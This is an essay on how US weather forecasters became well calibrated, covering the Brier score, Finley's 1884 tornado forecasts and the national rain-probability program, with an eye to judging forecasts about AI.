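# How Weather Forecasters Became Well Calibrated, and How Forecasters of AI Compare

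## What it means for a forecaster to be good, and what might make one good

A probability forecast assigns a number to a future event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower will default. A long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's numbers are good, but one outcome rarely can, since a forecaster who says 70% expects a dry day three times in ten. Psychologists who have collected such runs from professionals have often found them overconfident, with events they called nearly certain failing to happen far too often. Weather forecasters are the best-known exception, and those in the United States have built a public record since 1965, when they began issuing rain probabilities nationwide.

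The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, a blog post, quotes a book's comparison of two studies that shows how large the gap can be. When weather forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, about 15% of the patients had it. The comparison may be a little unfair to the doctors, because someone who dreads sending a sick patient home has a reason to give a high number whatever they believe. But that probably doesn't explain all of a 75-percentage-point difference.

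The reason the two professions differ matters well outside meteorology and medicine. People now publish probabilities that an AI system will reach some score on a test within a year, that AI will do most human work by some date, or that it will cause a catastrophe. Many of these forecasts can't be checked for years, so there is no long record of results to judge them by. How far to trust them then depends on whether the forecasters work under the conditions that made weather forecasters good, and those conditions are not obvious.

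### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster can be good in several ways, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose that over 100 days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 20 days, and it rains on 16 of them. On the other 80 days, the forecaster gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 8.

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, which means the stated probabilities match how often it rained. Rain fell on 16 of the 20 days given an 80% chance and on 8 of the 80 days given a 10% chance. Meteorologists also call this reliability, though real records never match so exactly. Rain fell on 24 of the 100 days, so the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, is 24%. Meteorologists call the base rate climatology and treat it as the forecast to beat, since anyone can look it up in an almanac. The forecaster also has some resolution, because they separated likely days from unlikely ones,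 while the almanac gives every day the same chance of rain.

The usual way to put one number on all this is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, the meteorologist who introduced it in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the example:

- 16 wet days at 80% cost 0.2² = 0.04 each, or 0.64 in all
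- 4 dry days at 80% cost 0.8² = 0.64 each, or 2.56
- 8 wet days at 10% cost 0.9² = 0.81 each, or 6.48
- 72 dry days at 10% cost 0.1² = 0.01 each, or 0.72

Dividing the total of 10.4 by 100 days gives 0.104. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief.

A score of 0.104 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who forecast the almanac's 24% every day would have scored 0.182. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes, which here is 1 − 0.104/0.182, or 0.43.

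Where did the improvement come from? Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, goes through several ways of taking the Brier score apart, of which psychologists most often use one that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It has three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, and depends only on the weather. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event then happened, so despite the name, a larger value is worse. Here it is zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of days and the overall base rate, which here is (20 × 0.56² + 80 × 0.14²) / 100 = 0.0784. Uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution is 0.1824 + 0 − 0.0784 = 0.104, as before.

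The split is worth the trouble because it shows how differently forecasters can fail on the same 100 days.

| What the forecaster says | Uncertainty | Reliability (miscalibration) | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 20 days, 10% on 80 | 0.1824 | 0 | 0.0784 | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 100% and 0% on those same days | 0.1824 | 0.016 | 0.0784 | 0.120 | 0.34 |
| 24% every day | 0.1824 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 0 |
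| 50% every day | 0.1824 | 0.0676 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.37 |

A forecaster who gives the base rate of 24% every day is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, so good calibration alone doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Yates complained that psychologists had dwelt on calibration at the expense of more important things. Yates reproduces the record of a Chicago rain forecaster who came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution. Giving the right base rate still takes some knowledge. A banker knows roughly how many personal loans go bad and most other people don't, so a banker's constant forecast would be far better than a passer-by's.

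Saying 50% every day looks modest but is much worse than saying 24%. Yates found that people in an experiment drifted toward 50% when they felt they knew little about a question, but 50% is sensible only for events that happen about half the time. The overconfident expert, who says 100% and 0%, sorts the days exactly as well as the first forecaster but loses part of the benefit by exaggerating. Anyone with the expert's record could easily correct this by relabeling "100%" as "80%" and "0%" as "10%". Relabeling can't do the same for someone who gives the same forecast every day, because those forecasts contain no information to recover.

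Raw Brier scores also mislead when two forecasters face different events. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 on patients of whom 10% had the disease, and the other scoring 0.23 on patients of whom 45% had it. Always saying 10% would have scored 0.09 on the first set of patients, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast. Always saying 45% would have scored about 0.25 on the second set, so the second diagnostician had a little skill despite the worse score. The same problem arises in weather forecasting. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared forecasts of the probability of precipitation, which is the chance of measurable rain or snow at a point in the forecast area during a set period. One company's periods were 24 hours long and the others' were 12. Over 24 hours the base rate was nearer to a half,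 which makes the task harder, so the company would have had a worse Brier score even with equal skill. The skill score corrects for this by dividing by the uncertainty.

### Learning what happened and learning how one is doing

Forecasters can get two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is learning what happened after each forecast, such as that it rained after a forecast of 80%. Performance feedback is learning how one's forecasts have scored as a set, for instance from a table showing that it rained on only 14 of the 20 days with an 80% forecast. Most working people get at least some outcome feedback, but they get performance feedback only if somebody records the forecasts and calculates the scores.

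Outcomes alone might not teach calibration. A forecaster who says 80% when the true chance of rain is 70% will still see rain most of the time, and no single dry day reveals the mistake. Even the table needs many entries to show it. Over 20 such days, the error amounts to two fewer wet days than forecast, but luck alone moves the count by about two in either direction. Over 200 days, the error amounts to 20 fewer wet days while luck moves the count by six or seven, so the forecaster can tell the error from luck and learn from it.

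Showing people their results may not always be enough for them to learn. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe how Daniel Kahneman, later famous for research on errors of judgment, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt sure that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. This is one person's recollection, and the statistics concerned the assessments in general, with no stated probabilities to correct.

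### When experience produces skill

By around 1990, two bodies of research on expertise seemed to contradict each other. Psychologists of decision-making kept finding experts who judged badly, while cognitive scientists kept finding experts who outperformed novices at nearly everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both were right about the experts they studied. The decision researchers had looked mostly at fields concerned with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In Shanteau's theory, competence requires knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills and good decision strategies. It also requires a task with suitable characteristics, a requirement that researchers had neglected.

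Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, depending on the part of the job. In Shanteau's account, the tasks that experts did well tended to be repetitive and more predictable, to come with feedback, and to concern things more than behavior. People could break these tasks into parts and analyze them objectively, often with decision aids, and people expected some errors.

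This list is useful, but its traits tend to occur together. A repetitive task usually provides more feedback too, and predictable tasks are the ones for which people manage to build decision aids, so comparing professions cannot show which trait is responsible for good performance. Some of the traits may be results of expertise, since a competent profession will build its own aids and keep its own records. Weather also fits the list imperfectly, because the atmosphere is always changing.

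The psychologist Robin Hogarth emphasized how feedback affects what people learn from experience. He called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate and connects outcomes to the judgments that preceded them, and "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading. His best example of a wicked environment is the case of an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. The physician's hands were spreading the infection from one patient to the next, so more experience would only have made the doctor more confident.

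Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turned the idea into a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. For example, a manager who uses a test to choose employees never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. The local university may lower its standards, making new applicants unlike the old ones. Or the firm may give its recruits excellent mentors and then credit the test with the results of the mentoring. Collecting more cases helps with noise, but not necessarily with any of these problems. Change over time is usually wicked too, unless people can learn its pattern, as they do with the seasons.

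Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes a passage in which Hogarth uses the meteorologist as his example of a person in a kind environment. The meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and finds out promptly and accurately whether the forecast was right. Hogarth contrasts this with an emergency room doctor, who sees how patients respond in the first hours and then loses sight of them. The doctor's diagnosis also leads to treatment, which changes what the doctor later observes, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain.

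Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion, although they had expected to disagree. Klein had spent a career studying people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. The two settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have high validity, which they define as stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". An environment can be uncertain and still have high validity. In poker, for example, good play improves the odds even though it loses many hands. Picking individual stocks lacks high validity, and so does long-term political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better than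 untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein also noticed that professionals can be expert at some parts of their work and not others. Weather forecasters do better at routine temperature and rain than at hail. There is good evidence that they do the routine part well. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart and two co-authors, 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely with one another. Expertise is also uneven in other professions, with worse consequences. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, grow confident, and carry that confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, rare and ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein think weather forecasters are less prone to this and typically decline to judge matters outside their competence.

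These accounts explain less about calibration than people tend to assume. Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, the rapid recognition of a familiar pattern, while a forecaster estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is often reasoning slowly over maps and model output. More importantly, forecasters can be calibrated even in an unpredictable environment, where resolution is impossible. Someone who always gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), hold that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. That seems right about learning which cues matter, but too strong about learning how often one is wrong. The stockbroker who cannot beat the market could at least have found that out, so the overconfidence needs a separate explanation.

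### Seven conditions

Taken together with the arithmetic of scoring, the three accounts yield seven conditions that a forecasting profession can have, partly have or lack.

1. Many similar cases. Without them there is no meaningful base rate, and a calibration table never fills up enough to separate error from luck.
2. Outcomes known soon. A forecaster who learns the result tomorrow still remembers the reasoning behind the forecast and can change it before the next one.
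3. Outcomes measured clearly by someone else. A rain gauge leaves little to argue about, and the person reading it has no stake in the forecast. The typhoid doctor had neither protection.
4. A stable process. What held during the years of learning must still hold when the forecaster applies it, or must change in a way that people can learn, like the seasons.
5. A score that rewards honesty against a baseline. The score has to be proper, so that exaggerating does not pay, and it has to show whether the forecaster beat the base rate.
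6. Independent guidance. Guidance means forecasts from physical or statistical models, which human forecasters see before issuing their own. Kahneman and Klein note that where cues are weak, simple formulas tend to beat people because they apply the cues consistently.
7. Rewards for accuracy. Somebody has to care about the score. A forecaster whose employer pays for drama, or for reassurance, may know the right probability and publish another one.

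The support for these is uneven. Shanteau, Hogarth, and Kahneman and Klein all include some version of predictability and good feedback, which together cover the first four. Shanteau's discussion of decision aids gives some support for guidance. The support for an honest score comes from the mathematics of scoring, and none of the three accounts emphasizes it. The main support for rewards is a remark by Kahneman and Klein that people who face direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise.

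### Four rival explanations

A public weather office that issues rain forecasts every day comes close to having all seven conditions at once. This makes its success hard to interpret, because at least four explanations fit it.

Weather forecasters may be well calibrated because they get feedback. They make a prediction, see the result the next day, and adjust. After thousands of rounds, the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If feedback is the cause, people in other fields should improve once they see their results, and weather forecasters should be noticeably worse at predicting events they seldom see.

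Perhaps rain a day ahead is predictable enough that competent people would forecast it well under almost any conditions. If so, skill should fall as forecasts reach further into the future, even when forecasts are carefully scored. This explains resolution better than calibration, because, as the coin tosses show, a forecaster can be well calibrated even about events that are impossible to predict.

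A third possibility is that forecasters are good because their guidance is good. They start from numbers that physicists and statisticians have already worked out, and a person who copied well-calibrated numbers would look well calibrated without having learned anything. If so, forecasters' records should improve when the models improve and worsen when the models worsen.

Finally, a forecaster might be good because of the institution they work for, such as a weather service that records every forecast, scores it by a fixed rule and wants it to be right. If so, two groups with the same data and outcomes could still publish quite different probabilities, because their employers want different things from them.

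These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice about AI. If weather forecasters became well calibrated mainly through feedback, forecasters of AI could get much better by making many short-range forecasts and scoring them. If the main reason was that weather is predictable, they would mostly learn from scoring how little they can know. If it was guidance from models, they need good models of AI progress before they need better judgment. If it was institutions, the first thing to ask about any forecast of AI is who pays the forecaster and for what.

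## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the search for a fair score

Governments began issuing weather forecasts in the 1850s and 1860s. People were soon arguing about how good the forecasts were, but few thought hard about how to measure it. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, dates the first serious discussion of the question to July 1884, when John Park Finley published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather stations.

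Finley divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. From March to May 1884, he studied the weather maps for 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. and decided whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted "favorable" as right if at least one funnel cloud passed through the district in that time, and "unfavorable" as right if none did. Finley reported the results month by month. Added together, they look like this:

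| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. He printed percentages like this one without comment, and they make his forecasts look very good.

Tornadoes are rare, and in August a letter writer to *Science*, who signed only as "G", pointed out that an ignoramus could forecast none all season and be right at least 95% of the time. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that "G" was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though there is no proof. Gilbert made the same argument under his own name in September, two months after Finley's paper. Anyone who said "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley avoided 28 of that person's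 errors but made 72 new ones.

Finley's forecasts did show some skill, though. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one. Gilbert himself thought the results showed encouraging progress. Percent correct hides this skill, and trying to raise it would have taught Finley to stop forecasting tornadoes, even if he had kept careful records and checked them every month.

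### Taking out the easy cases and the lucky ones

Gilbert's first correction was to ignore the 2,680 occasions when Finley correctly forecast no tornado. That left 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or someone reported one. Finley's 28 hits gave him a score of 28/123, or 0.228.

Gilbert saw that this still gave credit for luck. Tornadoes turned up in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a person who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

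(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

On this measure a perfect forecaster gets 1, and anyone who always says the same thing gets 0.

In November the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different measure. Suppose that a fraction *i* of the questions went to an infallible witness, and the rest went to an ignorant one who says "tornado" at some fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. When a tornado is coming, the answer will be "tornado" a fraction *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the time. When none is coming, it will be "tornado" a fraction (1 − *i*)*j* of the time, because only the ignorant witness makes that mistake. Subtracting the second fraction from the first leaves *i*, which Peirce took as the measure of the forecaster's knowledge. For Finley it is

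28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

So Finley's record is what we would expect if someone who knew the answers had made about half of the forecasts and someone guessing had made the rest.

Why is one answer more than twice the other, when both allow for chance? The main reason is how they treat false alarms. Gilbert compared Finley's 72 false alarms with a total of about 120 cases, so they hurt a lot. Peirce compared them with the 2,752 cases without a tornado, so they hardly hurt at all. Imagine a bolder forecaster who issues 100 more tornado forecasts than Finley and catches 10 more tornadoes with them:

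| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Bolder forecaster | Chance above which it pays to say "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 50% |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0 | 0.164 | about 19% |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 | 0.686 | about 2% |

The bolder forecaster scores below Finley on Gilbert's measure but well above him on Peirce's. The last column shows why. In Peirce's measure, a hit adds 1/51 to the score and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so saying "tornado" raises the expected score whenever the chance of one is above the base rate of 1.8%. In Gilbert's measure, for someone with Finley's record, the chance has to be above about 19%. The bolder forecaster's extra warnings came true 10% of the time, so they raised the Peirce score and lowered the Gilbert score.

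The right cutoff depends on how much a missed tornado harms the people in its path compared with a needless alarm. A writer named Nichols came close to saying this in 1890, arguing that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast. As far as Murphy could find, nobody in the dispute asked how a scoring rule might change what forecasters chose to say.

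### Which tornadoes counted

All these measures rely on the count of 51 tornadoes, which Finley warned his readers not to take as given. He had reports from over 800 stations, but he wrote that the stations were too few to cover the districts and that some reports had not yet come in. A tornado that crossed empty prairie could easily have gone unrecorded.

Unreported tornadoes might have made Finley look either worse or better than he was. If 10 of his 72 false alarms were really tornadoes that nobody reported, Peirce's measure should have been 0.60. If instead 10 unreported tornadoes occurred where Finley forecast none, it should have been 0.43. Percent correct would barely change in either case, which is another sign of how little it depends on tornadoes.

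Finley later asked several people, including the meteorologist Henry Allen Hazen, to examine his forecasts for June 1885. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) consists mostly of complaints about Gilbert's method. Hazen doubted that observers had reported every tornado, and he found it hard to tell a tornado from any other destructive storm. He also disliked the district boundaries, because a tornado that struck five miles outside the district Finley had named counted as two errors under Gilbert's method, a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next.

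These are good objections, but Hazen's solution made the score depend on the scorer's choices. He gave partial credit for near misses, on a sliding scale of distance, and included other destructive storms at a lower weight. This raised Finley's score for June from 15% to 49%. Hazen chose the weights himself, months after the storms, as what he called a working hypothesis. Another critic, Curtis, scored the same month's forecasts and got 21% on Gilbert's first measure and 14% on the second. When Curtis also counted neighboring districts, the 21% became 40%. Friendly and hostile scorers could therefore honestly disagree about whether Finley's forecasts were any good.

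Clayton, who forecast the weather at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, had a better answer in 1889. He thought scoring might need some leniency, but that the scorer should state exactly how much, to keep out personal judgment. He also thought forecasts had value only where they beat what anyone could learn from the local climate, which is the idea behind today's skill scores. By 1892 Hazen instead wanted an expert to judge each forecast from the map the forecaster had used, and to ignore later maps. That would have graded the forecaster's reasoning without checking it against the weather that followed.

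### From yes or no to a number

Much of the difficulty came from making forecasters say yes or no. Scoring Finley's forecasts as definite predictions made him look reckless, but he had said only that conditions were "favorable" for tornadoes, which is a reasonable description of a 28% chance of something that normally happens 1.8% of the time.

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen came close to a solution in 1893, when he calculated that tornadoes had followed 28% of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. If Finley had stated those percentages, his Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, would have been 0.0153. Giving the base rate every time would have scored 0.0179. Treating his forecasts as 100% and 0% gives 0.0339, almost twice the error of the base rate. Using Köppen's percentages instead raises the skill score from −0.90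 to 0.14 without changing any of Finley's judgments. This overstates Finley's skill a little, since he could not have known the percentages in advance, but it gives a fair idea of how much information his forecasts contained. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle had arrived at the same figure, 0.142, in 1885, using a formula for the association between forecasts and events.

By 1893, the participants had worked out most of what a weather service needed to judge its yes-or-no forecasts. The German marine weather office had kept full tables of its forecasts and their outcomes since 1886, and Clayton urged the American service to do something similar. Meteorologists then largely forgot the mathematics. They reinvented Gilbert's first measure in 1949 and again in 1975, under two new names, and they reinvented Peirce's at least twice. Another of Doolittle's measures is now named after Heidke, who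 published it in 1926, almost 40 years after Doolittle. Murphy, who had studied forecast verification for decades, did not learn that Doolittle came first until he researched the history. It took only two months for a journal to publish a good correction of Finley's percentage, but that did not give forecasters a shared habit of scoring themselves properly.

Forecasters were also slow to adopt the idea of stating a probability. Historians used to credit it to William Ernest Cooke, who was Western Australia's first government astronomer, from 1896 (Hutchison, 1980, *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*). In 1906 Cooke published papers on attaching a measure of certainty to each forecast. But Murphy (1998) reports in *The early history of probability forecasts* that some weather forecasts included odds and probabilities before 1800. Cleve Hallenbeck may have been the first to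 describe the modern form, a numerical probability for a clearly defined event, in a 1920 paper, according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. By then the US Weather Bureau's office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical probabilities for the Pecos Valley, but the Bureau did not do so nationwide until 1965.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

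In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau described a problem that the critics of the 1880s had missed. He observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather, and that they then "hedge", or play the system, by announcing something other than what they believe. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

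Brier argued for the squared-error score with examples and did not give a formal proof that it meets this goal, but the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and announces *f*. If it rains, the penalty is (1 − *f*)², and if it stays dry, the penalty is *f*². The penalty the forecaster should expect is therefore

E(*f*) = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

To find the lowest value, differentiate with respect to *f*:

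E′(*f*) = −2*p*(1 − *f*) + 2(1 − *p*)*f* = 2(*f* − *p*)

This is zero only when *f* = *p*. The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so the point is a minimum, and the forecaster does best by announcing exactly what they believe. Rearranging the first formula shows what dishonesty costs:

E(*f*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term depends only on the forecaster's remaining uncertainty, so the forecast they state can't change it. The second term is the added penalty for stating a probability other than the one they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 100% raises it to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. Small exaggerations add very little, since saying 75% raises the penalty by only 0.0025.

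Percent correct works quite differently. The natural way to extend it to probabilities is to give a forecaster credit of *f* when it rains and 1 − *f* when it doesn't. The expected credit is

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*f*

This is a straight line in *f*, so the best forecast is 100% if *p* is above one half and 0% if it is below. A forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.58 for saying so and 0.70 for saying 100%. One who sees a 28% chance of a tornado does best to say there will be none. A forecaster trained on this score would learn to round every belief to yes or no, and trying harder to improve would make them more overconfident.

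The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, which may not be true of a forecaster with an employer or an audience.

Brier also published a calibration table for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, 40% of the time when it was between 60% and 79%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. With 85 forecasts spread over five groups, luck must account for some of this, but the large gap at the high end looks like overconfidence. The Weather Bureau had been trying the new score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and Brier attributed some of the early criticism to forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

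## Rain probabilities in the United States since 1965

In 1950 the Weather Bureau had a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but it still gave the public rain forecasts in words. The Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster in Hartford, Connecticut, was the first to issue regular rain probabilities in the 1950s, starting in 1955. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that the Bureau's offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco were doing the same by 1956 and 1957.

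One of the last local trials, at the Bureau's Philadelphia office, left a full set of numbers. Forecasters there wrote down a chance of rain four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965. Stallard explains in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that forecasts in words were unclear, because one forecaster might write "chance of rain" to mean 50% while another used the same phrase for anything under 20%. Forecasters who wanted to avoid criticism often dropped the qualifying words and announced rain or no rain, even when they couldn't know which to expect.

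The Philadelphia forecasters mostly used steps of 10 percentage points, and counted rain only if a measurable amount fell at the airport. This is how often it rained after each forecast, by the number of hours between the forecaster's weather map and the period in question:

| Stated chance | 12–24 hours | 24–36 hours | 36–48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 3% of 781 | 5% of 680 | 7% of 285 |
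| 10% | 10% of 198 | 11% of 304 | 16% of 191 |
| 20% | 19% of 157 | 25% of 197 | 21% of 124 |
| 30% | 33% of 68 | 34% of 70 | 34% of 46 |
| 40% | 37% of 49 | 44% of 55 | 33% of 30 |
| 50% | 52% of 23 | 54% of 24 | 31% of 16 |
| 60% | 61% of 61 | 50% of 70 | 52% of 27 |
| 70% | 69% of 32 | 69% of 29 | 70% of 10 |
| 80% | 80% of 35 | 84% of 19 | 2 of 2 |
| 90% | 83% of 41 | 80% of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| Over 90% | 89% of 18 | none | none |

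The 12-to-24-hour forecasts are remarkably well calibrated, partly by luck. With 35 forecasts of 80%, chance alone moves the observed frequency of rain by about 7 points in either direction, so nobody should expect exactly 80% again. The counts also cover the whole office. If five people shared the shifts equally, each made about seven forecasts of 80% in two years, far too few to check their own calibration at that level.

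For the period 36 to 48 hours ahead, the forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more only 3 times in 731, compared with 94 times in 1,462 for the nearest period. Their low probabilities still roughly matched how often it rained, but they could no longer pick out the wet days. From the counts in the table, their skill score against Philadelphia's actual rain frequency falls with lead time from about 0.39 to 0.23 and then 0.10. Stallard's own averages fall faster, from 41% to 5%. He concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not distinguish probabilities 10 points apart between 40% and 100%, and he suggested giving the public probabilities in coarser steps for that period.

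### The national program

The Bureau, which became the National Weather Service in 1970, took the program nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973) recall in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that forecasters and the public resisted the probabilities at first, but by the early 1970s seemed to regard them as an important part of the forecast.

"Rain" meant at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in the official gauge during a 12-hour period. Forecasters chose from a short list of probabilities. When Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler ran an experiment at the St. Louis office in the winter of 1972–73, the list had 13 values: 0%, 2%, 5%, every multiple of 10 up to 90%, and 100%. Twice a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability for each of the next three periods. At that rate, an office makes more than 2,000 forecasts a year and learns the outcome of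 each within about two days.

These rules ignore a lot of what people want to know about rain, such as how much will fall. Sangster and Manker (1986) complained in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* that the usual scoring treated a hundredth of an inch the same as six inches. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance and gets a hundredth of an inch, they wrote, will not feel as bad as one who gives 10% and gets a two-inch downpour. They wanted to forecast three amounts: a trace, 0.04 inch and 0.40 inch. Sangster, who had worked closely with the program since it began, said its basics had not changed in 20 years.

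A fixed rain threshold is frustrating for someone who wants better forecasts, but it is very useful for scoring them. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.04 inch changes the base rate, so last year's calibration table no longer applies. Using a short list of probabilities reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Sangster and Manker compared automatic forecasts that used 12 probability values with a version that used only six. The 12-value version improved the Brier score by 0.4% to 1.6%, depending on the period.

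### What forecasters thought the number meant

The official probability is the average chance of rain across the points in the forecast area, but forecasters usually assumed that the chance was the same everywhere, and the service checked the forecasts at one gauge. The people who issued these probabilities every day disagreed about what they meant.

In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to Weather Service forecasters and got 689 back, as Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, describe. Asked which definition they preferred, the forecasters split like this:

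| Preferred meaning of "chance of rain" | Share of forecasters |
|---|---|
| Chance of rain at a point (the official meaning) | 40.1% |
| Chance of rain somewhere in the area | 35.6% |
| Expected share of the area that gets rain | 14.5% |
| Something else | 9.8% |

If a forecaster is certain that showers will wet exactly half of a city but has no idea which half, the chance of rain at any given point is 50%, and so is the expected share of the city that gets wet. These two numbers are always mathematically equal, so the 14.5% could follow their own definition and still publish the official number. But the chance of rain somewhere in the city is 100%. A forecaster who used that meaning would publish much higher numbers on showery days and, when checked against the single gauge, would look badly biased toward rain even if they understood the weather perfectly.

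Some of the forecasters told Murphy and Winkler that they sometimes used their own definitions. Calibration has no meaning until people agree on what counts as rain, so an institution has good reason to choose one definition and score everybody by it. The official definition, which relies on a gauge, isn't necessarily the most useful one. Someone planning an outdoor event across the whole city might prefer another.

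About half of the forecasters surveyed also said that their impression of how the public understood the numbers affected what they issued, a problem that a shared definition does not solve. Some moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, and others toward the base rate. The Brier score does little to discourage this, because a small departure from what a forecaster believes worsens the expected score only slightly. The two habits also partly cancel when an office pools its forecasts. If two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 70%, one may issue 80% and the other 60%. An office can therefore have a better calibration table than its individual forecasters.

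### Who saw the scores

The service began scoring its forecasts soon after the national start. *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967* (Dickey, 1967) covered the Western Region's second year. The Central Region had a "verification printout" by 1967, when Lawrence Hughes wrote a memorandum about using it to improve rain forecasts. A national summary, *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary* (Polger, 1983), included a section on precipitation forecasts from 1966 to 1981.

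By the 1980s, according to Sangster and Manker, a typical scoring system showed its users how often rain had followed each stated probability, both for the public forecast and for the automatic forecast that the forecaster had seen first. It also gave the Brier scores of both. Users therefore received full performance feedback. Sangster and Manker thought that their own more detailed tables could identify an office with a problem, but that dividing the tables by forecaster might leave too few cases to be worthwhile.

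Under the National Weather Service's more recent rules, a forecaster's career does not depend directly on the score. *Verification* (2022), an instruction to the service's staff, bars managers from using scores as criteria for rating a person's forecasting. The stated reason is that scores alone seldom capture the quality of a set of forecasts, and that no two forecasters face the same weather. Managers may still treat a score as a sign of excellence or of a need to improve, and a very good one can help a forecaster win an award. The instruction also asks managers to keep individual scores confidential.

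The first directive for the National Weather Service's performance program already banned rating people by their scores. By the time of its *Verification* (2011), the service had also agreed with the employees' union that only local managers and the person in charge of aviation forecasting at an office could see other forecasters' individual scores for airport forecasts. Forecasters can look up their own airport scores and those of the whole office.

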